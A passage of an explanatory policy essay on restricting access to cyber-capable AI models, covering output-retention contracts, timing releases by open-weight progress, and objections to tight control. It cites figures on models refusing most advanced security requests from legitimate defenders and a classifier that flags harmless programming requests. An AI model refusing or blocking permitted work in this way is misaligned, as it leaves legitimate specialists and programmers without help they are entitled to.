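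Contracts could limit what users keep. OpenAI's listed controls for Daybreak include identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations, but not a duty to delete outputs. Such a duty could work for a bank or a software company that has a reputation to lose and submits to audits, but it wouldn't stop anyone who opened an account under a false name. Requiring users to delete everything would also defeat the purpose of a programme for defenders, who need to keep their repairs and tests. It seems more sensible to require them to delete detailed reports once a flaw is repaired, and to ban them from selling their logs or training models on them.

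Developers can also time a release by the progress of open-weight models. Holding back a capability achieves less once anyone can download a model that has it, and in cybersecurity open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Developers could therefore set a review date for each restriction, based on the expected lag, and bring it forward if a strong open-weight model appears early.

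Saved material can bring that date forward. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, open-weight models gained five points a month, and a user's saved files added 12 points at first and about 5 after three months. Suppose a task becomes dangerous when a model reaches 20 points above the open-weight level at the time access ends. Open-weight models would reach that level in four months on their own and in about three with the saved files. A developer that times its release by the open-weight lag should therefore test those models both with and without saved files.

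### Objections to tighter control

The benefit of rules about saved files may be small. In the same example, everything the programmer saved was worth about two and a half months of ordinary open-weight progress. If a restriction can hold back a capability for only half a year anyway, elaborate rules may not be worth the trouble for most users and most tasks. This argument is weaker for a dangerous task that open-weight models can't yet do at all, because the saved help is worth most in the first few months, when the restriction is supposed to offer protection.

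Tight limits also restrict people who want to make systems safer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have met high refusal rates from frontier models. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red access, carried out 95.0%. These requests were for the riskiest kinds of work, so a low rate for the public is intended, but a legitimate specialist without the highest level of access would get almost no help with them.

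Anthropic made a similar tradeoff to bring back Fable. Its new classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Since weaker models could do the same work, the change may have hindered ordinary programmers more than attackers.

Scientific American warns that sudden withdrawals could also push defenders, especially outside the United States, towards weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. The article mentions that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. While defenders are without the model, such flaws could remain in place for someone else to find.

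Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was choosing company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A published process would also give independent researchers a way to apply for the access they would need to run the combined tests described above. Toh and Jain's proposal for tiered access provides for outside auditors at every level where access is restricted.

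Defenders also keep what they learn. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos Preview, Mozilla's repairs would stay in Firefox, and its engineers would still have any tests and procedures they had saved. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 Sol to themselves for 13 days, which could have left them with months of useful material. A short preview is therefore more valuable to defenders than its length suggests, provided they use it to repair systems and record how they did it, and don't just collect more flaws than they can fix.
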